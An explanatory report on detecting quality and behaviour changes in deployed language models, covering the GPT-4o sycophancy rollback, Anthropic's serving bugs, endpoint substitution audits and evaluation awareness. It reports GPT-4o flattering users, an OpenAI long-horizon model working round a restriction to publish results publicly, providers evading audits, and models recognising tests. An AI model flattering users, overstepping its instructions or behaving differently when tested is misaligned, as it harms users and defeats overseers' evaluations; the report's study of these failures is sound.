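On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an updated version of the model GPT-4o to users of its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first explanation of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

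A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the test results. The new version generally did well on offline evaluations, which are sets of prepared questions on subjects such as maths and coding, and the small number of real users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model said that it felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for flattery, and none of the evaluations required for a launch measured it. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and released the new version.

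The A/B test came closest to a blind test, since the model was answering real requests, but it had no ground truth. It measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. The A/B test used the same kind of ratings, so it was likely to share a bias toward flattery.

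OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and had decided by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Hidden requests could have found the flattery much sooner, but only if someone had thought to test for it. A tester could write a business plan with a fatal mistake, present it proudly and count the answers that don't mention the mistake. If the old version failed 5% of the time and the new one 20%, fewer than 30 requests would be enough, given the 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detection used earlier. Every user had the same faulty version, so a tester could have finished within minutes of the launch.

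The same 30 requests would have worked just as well before the launch, without any secrecy. Hidden maths and coding questions would probably have produced results as good as those of the offline evaluations. OpenAI said it was adding flattery tests to its launch process and would let behavioural problems block a launch even when the A/B results were good.

### Anthropic's three serving faults

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and offers them both directly and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. The answers are supposed to be equally good whichever chip or service a customer uses, but in August and early September 2025 they were not. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three overlapping faults in the serving system.

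One fault was a routing error. Anthropic had set up some servers for a coming feature that would let the model Sonnet 4 read up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. From 5 August, some ordinary short requests went to these servers and got worse answers. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent more of them there. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

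The routing was also "sticky". Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so a user could get poor answers for a whole conversation. About 30% of the people who used the coding tool Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. On the cloud services, the share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, and the fix had reached every platform by 18 September.

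The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured some TPU servers. A feature meant to speed up the servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change.

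The remaining fault took the longest to understand. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and sampling software picks one at random from the most probable. Claude models are too large for one chip, so the software has to compare probabilities across dozens of them. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token altogether. Some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could give different tokens the highest probability. The engineers added a workaround.

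In late August 2025 Anthropic's engineers rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The bug affected a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong ones. The errors depended on how many requests the chip was processing together and on whether a debugging tool was running, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and thinks it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient.

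Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, and it normally releases changes to a small "canary" group of users first. The evaluations missed the fall in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also admitted to relying too much on noisy evaluations. User complaints were confusing because the faults affected different models at different rates, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load change. Even so, Anthropic's public record of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), credits users' detailed reports with helping to identify and isolate the bugs.

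Companies notice outright failures much faster. On 16 June 2026, requests to Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models began to fail, at a rate that reached about 10%. Anthropic posted a notice six minutes after the errors began, according to its *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). A server can log a failed request automatically, but it records a bad answer the same way as a good one.

### When hidden requests would have found the serving faults

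Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were. If Sonnet 4 normally got 95% of a set of known-answer requests right and the wrong servers reduced this to 85%, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower overall accuracy by only 0.08 percentage points, which is almost impossible to notice. A tester who knew which server had answered each request could look at the misrouted ones separately, and about 43 of them would be enough to detect the drop.

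| Share of requests misrouted | Hidden requests needed, servers unknown | Hidden requests needed, servers known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (from 5 August) | 460,000 | 5,400 |
| 16% (worst hour, 31 August) | 1,300 | 270 |

A tester who sent 1,000 hidden requests a day and saw only the answers would have needed 15 months to detect the fault at its August rate. With the server records as well, the tester could have detected it by about 11 August, more than two weeks before Anthropic began investigating. Customers cannot normally see which server handled their request, so in practice only the company could have done this. Each request would also have to start a new conversation, because sticky routing would otherwise send them all to the same server.

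The company could have done even better by checking where requests were sent, without marking any answers. A short request on a long-context server is a fault in itself, and a sample of about 375 requests would have had a 95% chance of including one. Someone would have had to think of that check in advance, whereas a routine comparison between groups of servers would have found the problem anyway. For Vertex AI's customers, a tester would have needed at least 750,000 requests for the same chance of seeing one misrouted, so a fault that rare is hardly worth looking for in this way.

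Stray Thai characters are even easier to detect, because a program can look for them in every English answer without knowing the right answer or showing the conversation to an engineer. Anthropic has added a test for unexpected characters to its process for releasing changes. Running the same test on real traffic would cover far more answers than any stream of invented requests.

The compiler bug is the best argument for testing the live service, because it depended partly on how many requests the chip was processing together. A test on a lightly loaded machine might never have triggered it. A tester could have sent the same easy question thousands of times through the ordinary route and counted the failures, but Anthropic gave no failure rate, so it is impossible to say how soon this would have worked. Comparing the token probabilities with those from a copy known to work would have been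 more sensitive, because probabilities, like the blood-alcohol readings in Houston, can reveal a shift long before the answers become wrong.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a comment by Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on single pieces of code. His criticism is reasonable, because a unit test could give the sampling code a list of probabilities and check that it returned the largest. The correct answer would be certain, and the test would require almost no resources. But this bug appeared or disappeared depending on the surrounding operations, so a unit test might well have missed it.

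None of these servers performed better because it had detected a test. The hidden requests would therefore only have needed to take the same route as customers' requests, with no special treatment from software or staff. They would not have needed the convincing story that Houston's blind cases require.

### Continuous tests on the live service

In September 2025, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers, to catch problems like the routing error. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company's next major account of a fall in quality, came seven months later and does not mention the promise. It says that Anthropic could immediately confirm that its API (the interface for developers' software) and the system that runs the models were unaffected. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic was running the continuous evaluations,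 because other records might also have made such a quick answer possible.

This time the causes were changes to the product around the model. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default amount of reasoning to make it faster. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly less intelligent results, and it told users about the change, so this was more a poor decision than an undetected fault. It reversed the change on 7 April.

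A change to Claude Code on 26 March introduced a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, to save money. Instead, it kept clearing the reasoning at every turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated changes, one of them an experiment that ran only inside the company, made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

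Hidden requests would have caught this bug only if some test sessions had included a break of more than an hour. Programmers often take such breaks, but an automated test wouldn't include one unless someone designed it to.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm, but the company later ran a broader set of evaluations, found a 3% drop on one of them, and removed the instruction on 20 April. If the score fell from 95% to 92%, detecting the drop takes about 380 test cases. Running the broader set before release could have revealed the drop without any testing of the live service.

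Users again noticed the decline before Anthropic could explain it. Fortune (2026) reports that several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's replies. A developer that relies on complaints saves money on test cases, but its customers have to put up with the faults.

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes tests that OpenAI ran in production on Codex, its coding agent. In autumn 2025, more users were complaining about Codex, although the company's main product figures showed nothing wrong. The team already ran evaluations continuously, but it added some that ran directly on the production systems and on each type of hardware. It also made all OpenAI employees use the same setup as customers. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the team removed it. An analysis of user retention gave some support to that finding.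 Testing each type of hardware separately avoids the dilution that would have hidden Anthropic's routing error.

The team also found a bug that could make Codex switch languages mid-answer. It affected less than 0.25% of sessions. At a rate of 0.25%, a tester would need about 1,200 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The team found no single large cause for the complaints.

OpenAI's October 2025 investigation of Codex missed at least one fault. A version released on 1 October had begun removing settings that some users' programs needed to find fast mathematical libraries. The programs still worked, but some ran many times more slowly. The investigation compared Codex versions from before and after the fault and found equal performance, presumably because its test machines did not have the unusual setups that triggered the problem. The user who traced the cause, johnzfitch,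 says in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that he reported it on 8 January 2026 and that OpenAI merged a fix the next day.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a company tests five models on three kinds of chip every day, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will get about five false alarms a week, and engineers may start to ignore them. Reducing the chance to one in 1,000 would mean about one false alarm every two months. But each test would then need about 340 requests instead of 150 to detect a fall in a model's score from 95% to 90%, or about 5,000 requests a day across all 15 combinations. That is manageable for a company that serves millions of people.

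### The model that OpenAI withdrew from its own staff

In 2026, OpenAI gave some staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, then paused access because the model was doing things that existing evaluations had not predicted. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, while this one often kept looking for a way round it. In one case it spent an hour finding a way to publish its results on a public website, although its instructions were to share them only inside the company. The fault was in the model, and the serving system was working normally.

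Short evaluations are poor at predicting serious breaches because they give the model few opportunities to commit one. Suppose the chance of a breach is 0.1% at each step. A 20-step test has a 2% chance of including one, while a 2,000-step job has an 86% chance. The real gap may be wider, because OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions. If the risk rises as a session goes on, testers cannot make up for short tests by running more of them. OpenAI also describes cases in which each action looked acceptable but the sequence did not, so checking actions one by one was not enough.

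A hidden test for this model would be a long, realistic job with a restriction that the model could get round if it persisted. The tester would not know the right answer but would check whether the model had kept to the restriction. Each job might take hours or days, so testers could run only a small number. If the model completed twenty jobs without a breach, its true breach rate could still be as high as 14%. OpenAI did not publish how many jobs its staff had given the model or how many went wrong, so outsiders cannot work out how quickly hidden jobs would have exposed the problem.

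Limited, monitored use by staff served the same purpose as a covert proficiency test. The jobs were real, which made them realistic but also meant that the model can cause actual harm. OpenAI quickly closed the model's public submission, but other people had already seen it and used the method in their own work.

During the pause, OpenAI turned the incidents into new evaluations. It also trained the model to retain instructions for longer and built a monitor that watches each job from start to finish and can stop it. To check the new safeguards, the company replayed a few of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

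OpenAI found that doing better on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use, but the account gives no numbers, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The model does not always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, partly because its output is random, so a single clean replay proves little.

Tests made from past incidents are realistic, but they mainly check for faults the company already knows about. A model could also learn to avoid a fault in those particular situations while keeping the general tendency. OpenAI could check for this by training the model on half of the incidents and testing it on the other half.

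## Detecting a changed model behind a commercial interface

Anthropic could trace its 2025 faults because it had the server records, while its customers had only the model's answers. Businesses usually reach a model through an endpoint, the address their software sends requests to, and must trust the seller about which model replies. Several research groups have built tests that customers can run from outside. Like blind test cases, these tests send requests that the seller is supposed to treat as real. Most need no ground truth because they compare the endpoint's answers with its own earlier answers or with those of a trusted copy of the model.

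### Why one name can cover several models

Developers update their models, and some model names point to the latest version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

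Sellers can also save money by changing what they run, and Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe the main ways in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. Quantization stores a model's weights less precisely, for example in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. The model then needs less memory and often runs faster, but its answers change slightly. A seller may also reroute requests to a variant with spare capacity when busy, or dishonestly substitute a smaller model while charging for the larger one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls it "dilution" when a seller sends only a fraction of requests to the cheaper model.

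Some resellers seem to substitute models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell well-known models in countries where the developers don't offer them. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and audited three. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own interface and about 37% through the resellers. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a test that matches answers to known models. Zhang and colleagues caution that an unreliable service could also lower a score, and that even a match with another model is only probable evidence of substitution.

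### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early study of such changes. It asked the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, with an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while that of the older GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 had largely stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. Without the instruction, its accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%, so most of the drop came from GPT-4 no longer following the instruction.

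The first version of the study used only prime numbers. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an article written in response, pointed out that a model could then score 100% by always answering "prime". In the article's own test of 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime and the June version called almost all of them composite. The article concluded that neither version could do the task. It also distinguished capability, which a model acquires in its long initial training, from behaviour, which developers change often and cheaply by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). A change in behaviour therefore does not show that a model has lost a capability.

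The percentages above come from the revised study, which used 500 primes and 500 composites and still found a large drop. The disagreement probably arose because the two groups used different kinds of composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so about four in five were divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The critics used products of two primes and left out any number with a factor below 30. The March version could identify 16,450 as even, but for harder numbers it listed possible divisors without trying them. The model probably never had the ability to test hard numbers, and by June it had stopped checking easy ones.

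According to the article, the distinction does little to help a customer whose software has stopped working. In June, for example, GPT-4 more often added text around its code, so a program that ran the answer directly would fail even if the code was correct.

OpenAI offered the March and June versions separately, so the study did not have to determine whether the model had changed. Later methods try to detect such changes.

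### Comparing samples of answers

A language model gives varying answers to the same question, so a single different answer proves nothing. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two samples instead. One comes from the endpoint and the other from a reference, such as a copy of an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to run. For each prompt they calculate

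distance = (agreement within the reference) + (agreement within the endpoint) − 2 × (agreement between the two)

Agreement is the average number of positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose a prompt asks for a colour in one word. The reference model returns "blue" 70% of the time and "red" 30%, while the endpoint returns each half the time. Two reference answers agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, two endpoint answers with probability 0.50, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer with probability 0.50. The distance is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. If the two models were the same, it would be zero, apart from chance.

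To allow for chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, the tester reports a difference. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the median power was 77.4% against quantized models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made).

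Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints through which nine companies sold Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They flagged 11, including all of Perplexity's, and no audit cost more than a dollar. Some endpoints differed from Meta's weights as much as a completely different model would. The paper discloses that Liang had co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed.

This test is much weaker when a seller diverts only some requests to another model. If the diverted fraction is ε, the distance shrinks to ε² times its full value. In the colour example, diverting 10% of requests reduces it from 0.08 to 0.0008. Cai and colleagues tried this with quantized versions of two large Llama models, and the test did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from the quantized version.

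*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* describes Stability Monitor, a service that repeats this kind of comparison every few hours (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026). The service sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It then measures how far the new answers are from the baseline answers, after allowing for the spread within each group. As before, shuffling the answers shows whether chance could explain the distance. To limit false alarms, the service adds up the evidence from successive checks and reports a change only when the total passes a threshold. The latest answers then become the new baseline.

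In trials on a local server, the service detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and quantization at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. On live endpoints for the model Kimi K2 in November 2025, the service reported a change at nearly every check of the provider DeepInfra and no changes at Moonshot, the model's developer. In December it reported a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

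### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Some endpoints return the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens along with the answer. These can reveal a change sooner than the answer does. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logarithms of the probabilities. These fluctuate slightly from one request to the next, so the method averages them for each token. With m tokens, and averages aᵢ before and bᵢ after, the statistic is

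S = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₘ − bₘ|) / m

Suppose three tokens have averages of −0.40, −1.50 and −3.00 one week and −0.55, −1.20 and −3.30 the next. The averages differ by 0.15, 0.30 and 0.30, so S, the mean difference, is 0.25. If shuffling the two weeks' readings almost never gives an S above 0.05, something has changed.

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding random noise. They scored each method by AUROC, a measure of how well it distinguishes altered models from unaltered ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Their method scored 0.915, compared with 0.670 for model equality testing, and could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly sampling would cost $0.14 a year with their method and $146 with model equality testing.

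They also monitored 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months. They set a much stricter threshold for these, partly because nobody could confirm which alarms were real. A change counted only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so the shift in the example would not have counted. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

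The study found no changes at OpenAI in 6.9 years of observation, summed across endpoints. By the 3/n rule, that is consistent with up to 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, half the average rate across all providers. The method's main weakness is that only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many providers, returned the probabilities it relies on.

### B3IT and inputs on which two tokens tie

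B3IT, the method introduced in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), gets similar sensitivity from the answers alone. It sets the temperature to zero, so the model always picks its most probable token. On most prompts, a small change in the model then has no visible effect, because the same token remains the most probable. But if two tokens are tied as most probable, the answer varies between them, and even a tiny change can break the tie. The paper shows mathematically that as the temperature approaches zero, a small change becomes almost impossible to detect on an ordinary prompt and very easy to detect on a tied one.

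Exact ties should be extremely rare, but rounding makes them more common, and small fluctuations on the server can then change which answer the model gives. To find tied prompts, B3IT sends random one-token prompts three times each and keeps any that produce different answers. A prompt with an even two-way tie passes this check 75% of the time.

B3IT then collects 50 reference answers to each tied prompt. The simplest test reports a change if a token appears only in the old answers or only in the new ones. With a two-way tie and n new answers, the chance of a false alarm is about 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, or 25% for three answers and 0.2% for ten.

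In practice, B3IT uses five prompts with three new answers each, and measures how far each token's share of the answers has moved from the reference. Suppose the reference answers are half "A" and half "B". If all three new answers are the same, the difference is 0.5, and if they split two to one, it is 0.17. The average difference is 0.25 if nothing has changed. If the ties have broken, so that each prompt always gets the same answer, the difference is 0.5 on every prompt. The chance of getting 0.5 on all five prompts when nothing has changed is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%.

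On altered versions of nine small models, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best version of model equality testing cost $67 a year to reach 0.88.

For the live test, Chauvin and colleagues searched 93 endpoints and found at least one tied prompt on 53 of them. They checked those 53 daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these, in which the company redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model, Ministral 3 14B. A customer who hadn't read the changelog would have had no other warning. In a later search of 131 endpoints, 78% had at least one tied prompt.

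The tied prompts are specific to each model, and a change to the model may break the ties. The tester then has to find new prompts before monitoring can continue, whereas Stability Monitor can keep using the same ones.

### A test made of ordinary questions

All of these methods repeat prompts, and some of the prompts are very odd. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that would be harder for a provider to detect. It sends the endpoint 100 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, each only once. The tester also runs a trusted copy of the model and collects 100 answers to each prompt from it.

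The test scores every answer by how unexpected it is to the trusted copy. For each token in the answer, it finds the token's place in the copy's list of likely next tokens, takes the logarithm, and averages the results. It then works out what share of the copy's 100 answers score lower than the endpoint's answer. If the endpoint runs the same model, these shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. With n shares in increasing order, r₁ to rₙ, the Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven they are:

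ω² = 1/(12n) + the sum over i of ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

With four prompts, evenly spread shares would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the endpoint's shares are 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, ω² is about 0.02, which gives no sign of a changed model. If they are 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, ω² is about 0.51, above the 5% threshold of roughly 0.46. In that case, the endpoint's answers are more unexpected than the same model would be likely to produce.

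Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power as the share of diverted requests rose from zero to 100%. The average was between 0.39 and 0.64 for models quantized to 4 bits, better than model equality testing on all three models. For models quantized to 8 bits, it was 0.05 on two of the three, no better than the false alarm rate, and 0.13 on the third. The test detected hidden instructions to ignore the model's safety rules much more easily, with an average power above 0.85.

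On real endpoints, the test flagged Llama 3.2 3B at the providers Nebius and Novita in more than 95% of trials. It also avoided a mistake made by model equality testing, which flagged Mistral 7B at Hugging Face every time even though the only clear difference was a missing space at the start of each answer. When the researchers restored the space, model equality testing's detection rate fell to 21%.

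### How a provider could recognise the tests

A provider that recognises a test can answer it with the genuine model and use a cheaper one for other requests. Volkswagen's software similarly recognised official emissions tests by their speed patterns and reduced emissions during them. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could recognise tests by comparing incoming requests with a list of known test prompts, word for word or by similarity of meaning.

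| Method | Requests in one check | What a provider could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 250 | The same 25 prompts, ten times each |
| Stability Monitor | 800 | A fixed set of prompts with very short answers |
| Log probability tracking | 1 an hour | The letter "x", with one token of output and its probabilities |
| B3IT | 15 | Meaningless one-token prompts at temperature zero |
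| Rank-based uniformity test | 100 | Answers limited to 30 tokens |

None of these audits caught a provider cheating in this way, but they would have missed any successful cheating. Chauvin and colleagues argue that such cheating would be risky, because being caught would harm a provider's reputation more than an unannounced update would.

A provider can also block a test without recognising it. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there. Nothing suggests that OpenAI made the change because of auditors.

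Disguising a test makes it less sensitive. Without disguise, a tester can repeat a prompt to compare answers to the same question, and can choose strange prompts where the model's answers are most easily disturbed. The rank-based test gives up both advantages. It needs 10,000 answers from the trusted copy to make up for having only one answer per prompt, and it still mostly misses 8-bit quantization. It also works only for open-weight models, because the tester must run a trusted copy, which nobody outside OpenAI can do for GPT-4.1. Zhu and colleagues did not try the test against a provider that knew the method and diverted only the requests least likely to reveal the change.

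Another approach is to keep replacing the prompts. *KBF* (2026) uses harmless questions at the edge of what a model knows, where one model may keep giving a particular answer that others don't. The tester can write new questions whenever the old ones become known. The method caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money, with no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged models. With so few checks, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 17%.

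### When honest providers differ

Two honest providers can run the same model with different settings. For example, one may discourage repetition or add its own system prompt. *AgentProv* (2026) found that such system prompts can cause text-based tests to falsely flag honest providers as substituting a different model. Its test is instead based on which software tools the model selects.

A tester can avoid false accusations by raising the threshold until every legitimate setting passes, but the test may then miss real substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tried this with adapted versions of model equality testing and the rank-based test. With 200 requests, neither test ever detected a provider that diverted 10% of them.

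The company's own method relies on the fact that a provider's settings affect all the answers, while dilution affects only some. It first finds the temperature at which the whole batch of answers looks most normal to a trusted copy of the model. Then it scores each answer:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Surprise is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. If an answer's expected surprise is 80, with a standard deviation of 10, and its actual surprise is 115, its z-score is 3.5. The method counts the answers with z-scores above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than legitimate settings would normally produce.

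On 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest, the false alarm rate was never above 6.9%. In 13 of 16 trials, the method detected 10% dilution at least 69% of the time, again with 200 requests, each with a different prompt, at a total cost of less than $0.16. But when the substitute was the previous version of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with default settings, the method never detected it, even with twice as many requests. Customers may also be least likely to notice this kind of substitute.

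### A change is not always a decline

These tests can show that a model's answers have changed, but not whether they are worse. Gao and colleagues compared their distances with scores on programming problems and found that distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps. In one pair with a large distance, both models failed most of the problems, one by writing faulty code and the other by writing nonsense. Parasail's new hardware and Hugging Face's missing space also changed the output, but there was no evidence of harm.

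To find out whether quality has fallen, a tester still needs questions with known answers, such as the medical questions that exposed the resellers. These require far more requests than detecting a change, so it makes sense to run a change detector all the time and ask the questions only after an alarm. Because the detector compares the model only with its behavior when monitoring began, a model that was already bad then will pass every check as long as it stays equally bad.

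Changes in safety are harder to measure because unsafe answers may be rare. Kaplan argues that such a measurement needs the same checks as a laboratory scale. The tester should compare an unchanged model with itself to see how much the result varies by chance, and then measure models with deliberate changes of known size. If the test finds no change, the tester should state how large a change it could have missed.

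Kaplan followed these rules with two small open-weight models, fine-tuning them on medical advice and varying the share that was subtly harmful. The test questions covered, for example, whether a model would accept being shut down or help with a dangerous request. One model can reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers hardly changed until 90% of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. A customer who tested it only with reasoning on could have missed the problem, then encountered it after switching reasoning off to save money. A sensitive change detector would probably have picked up the fine-tuning in either case, but it would also have flagged a model trained only on correct advice.

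## Whether language models can tell a test from real use

Even if a company handles an audit like any other request, the model may recognise the test, and then the results may not hold for real users. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. A model with this ability may never mention that it suspects a test, and one that does may still behave as usual. Only a change in behaviour biases the results, but that is hard to measure, so much of the research has started with whether models can tell tests from real use.

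### Asking models to pick out the tests

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025 by showing nine leading models transcripts (records of conversations) and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 study used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and that the best AUROC was 0.83. In agentic work, where a model uses tools over many steps, the best AUROC was 0.95.

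AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting half. Suppose three test transcripts score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and two real ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The test transcript has the higher score in five of the six test-real pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

EvalDetectBench is a newer benchmark of the same kind. It has 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The tests range from exam questions to invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The real conversations are mainly coding sessions and chats from public collections. Twelve models acted as judges. After each transcript, the judge answered up to five questions, such as whether the user wanted a practical task done or wanted to measure the model's performance. The transcript's score is the share of answers that indicate a test.

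A low score may mean only that the tester asked the wrong question, because the results depend on the wording. Needham and colleagues used the same five questions for every model. Li and colleagues kept four of those and added 16. For each judge, they then tried all 21,699 possible sets of one to five questions on a fifth of the transcripts and kept the best set. The best of so many sets would look good partly by luck, so they checked the method on transcripts they had not used to choose the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still reached an AUROC of 0.91 there, and GPT-5.1 reached 0.82. Choosing questions for each model raised the AUROC by up to 0.08, though three of the six judges they compared gained nothing. One question that worked well for five of those six did no better than chance with GPT-5.4.

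On the full collection, AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older models. All three companies have released stronger models since, so today's best figure is probably higher.

Some of the tests contain obvious clues. One asked for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and added that someone would grade the final message. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the mention of grading as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 took the request for ordinary business. Anyone making a blind test case would leave that line out, so the AUROC should be lower for well-made blind cases than for a collection of public benchmarks. Some of the labels are also doubtful. Twenty transcripts labeled as real use contain prompts that were written for Anthropic by red-teamers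 (people who try to provoke bad answers), so a judge that calls them tests is arguably correct.

### From AUROC to a biased result

A model that suspects a test will sometimes suspect a real user too. Let d be the discovery rate and f the share of real conversations that the model mistakes for tests. If it behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and makes errors at a fixed rate otherwise, then

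measured error rate / real error rate = (1 − d) / (1 − f)

The table shows the result for a model that mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, assuming the scores for tests and real use follow bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Discovery rate | Measured error rate as a share of the real one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 26% | 78% |
| 0.89 | 54% | 49% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 26% |

At 0.89, a hidden test would show about half of the real errors. But if a model suspected half of all tests and half of real conversations, the ratio would be 1 and the measurement would be accurate.

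These discovery rates probably overstate how often a model notices a test when nobody has asked it about tests, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound. However, the bound holds only if models answer honestly. A model could hide its awareness by giving wrong answers, and neither benchmark checked for this.

### Recognising the writer instead of the test

A judge can also get a good score without recognising tests. Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions, about 50 from each of six models. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the most like real use. Which model wrote a session accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the scores, though every session was real and it should have accounted for none.

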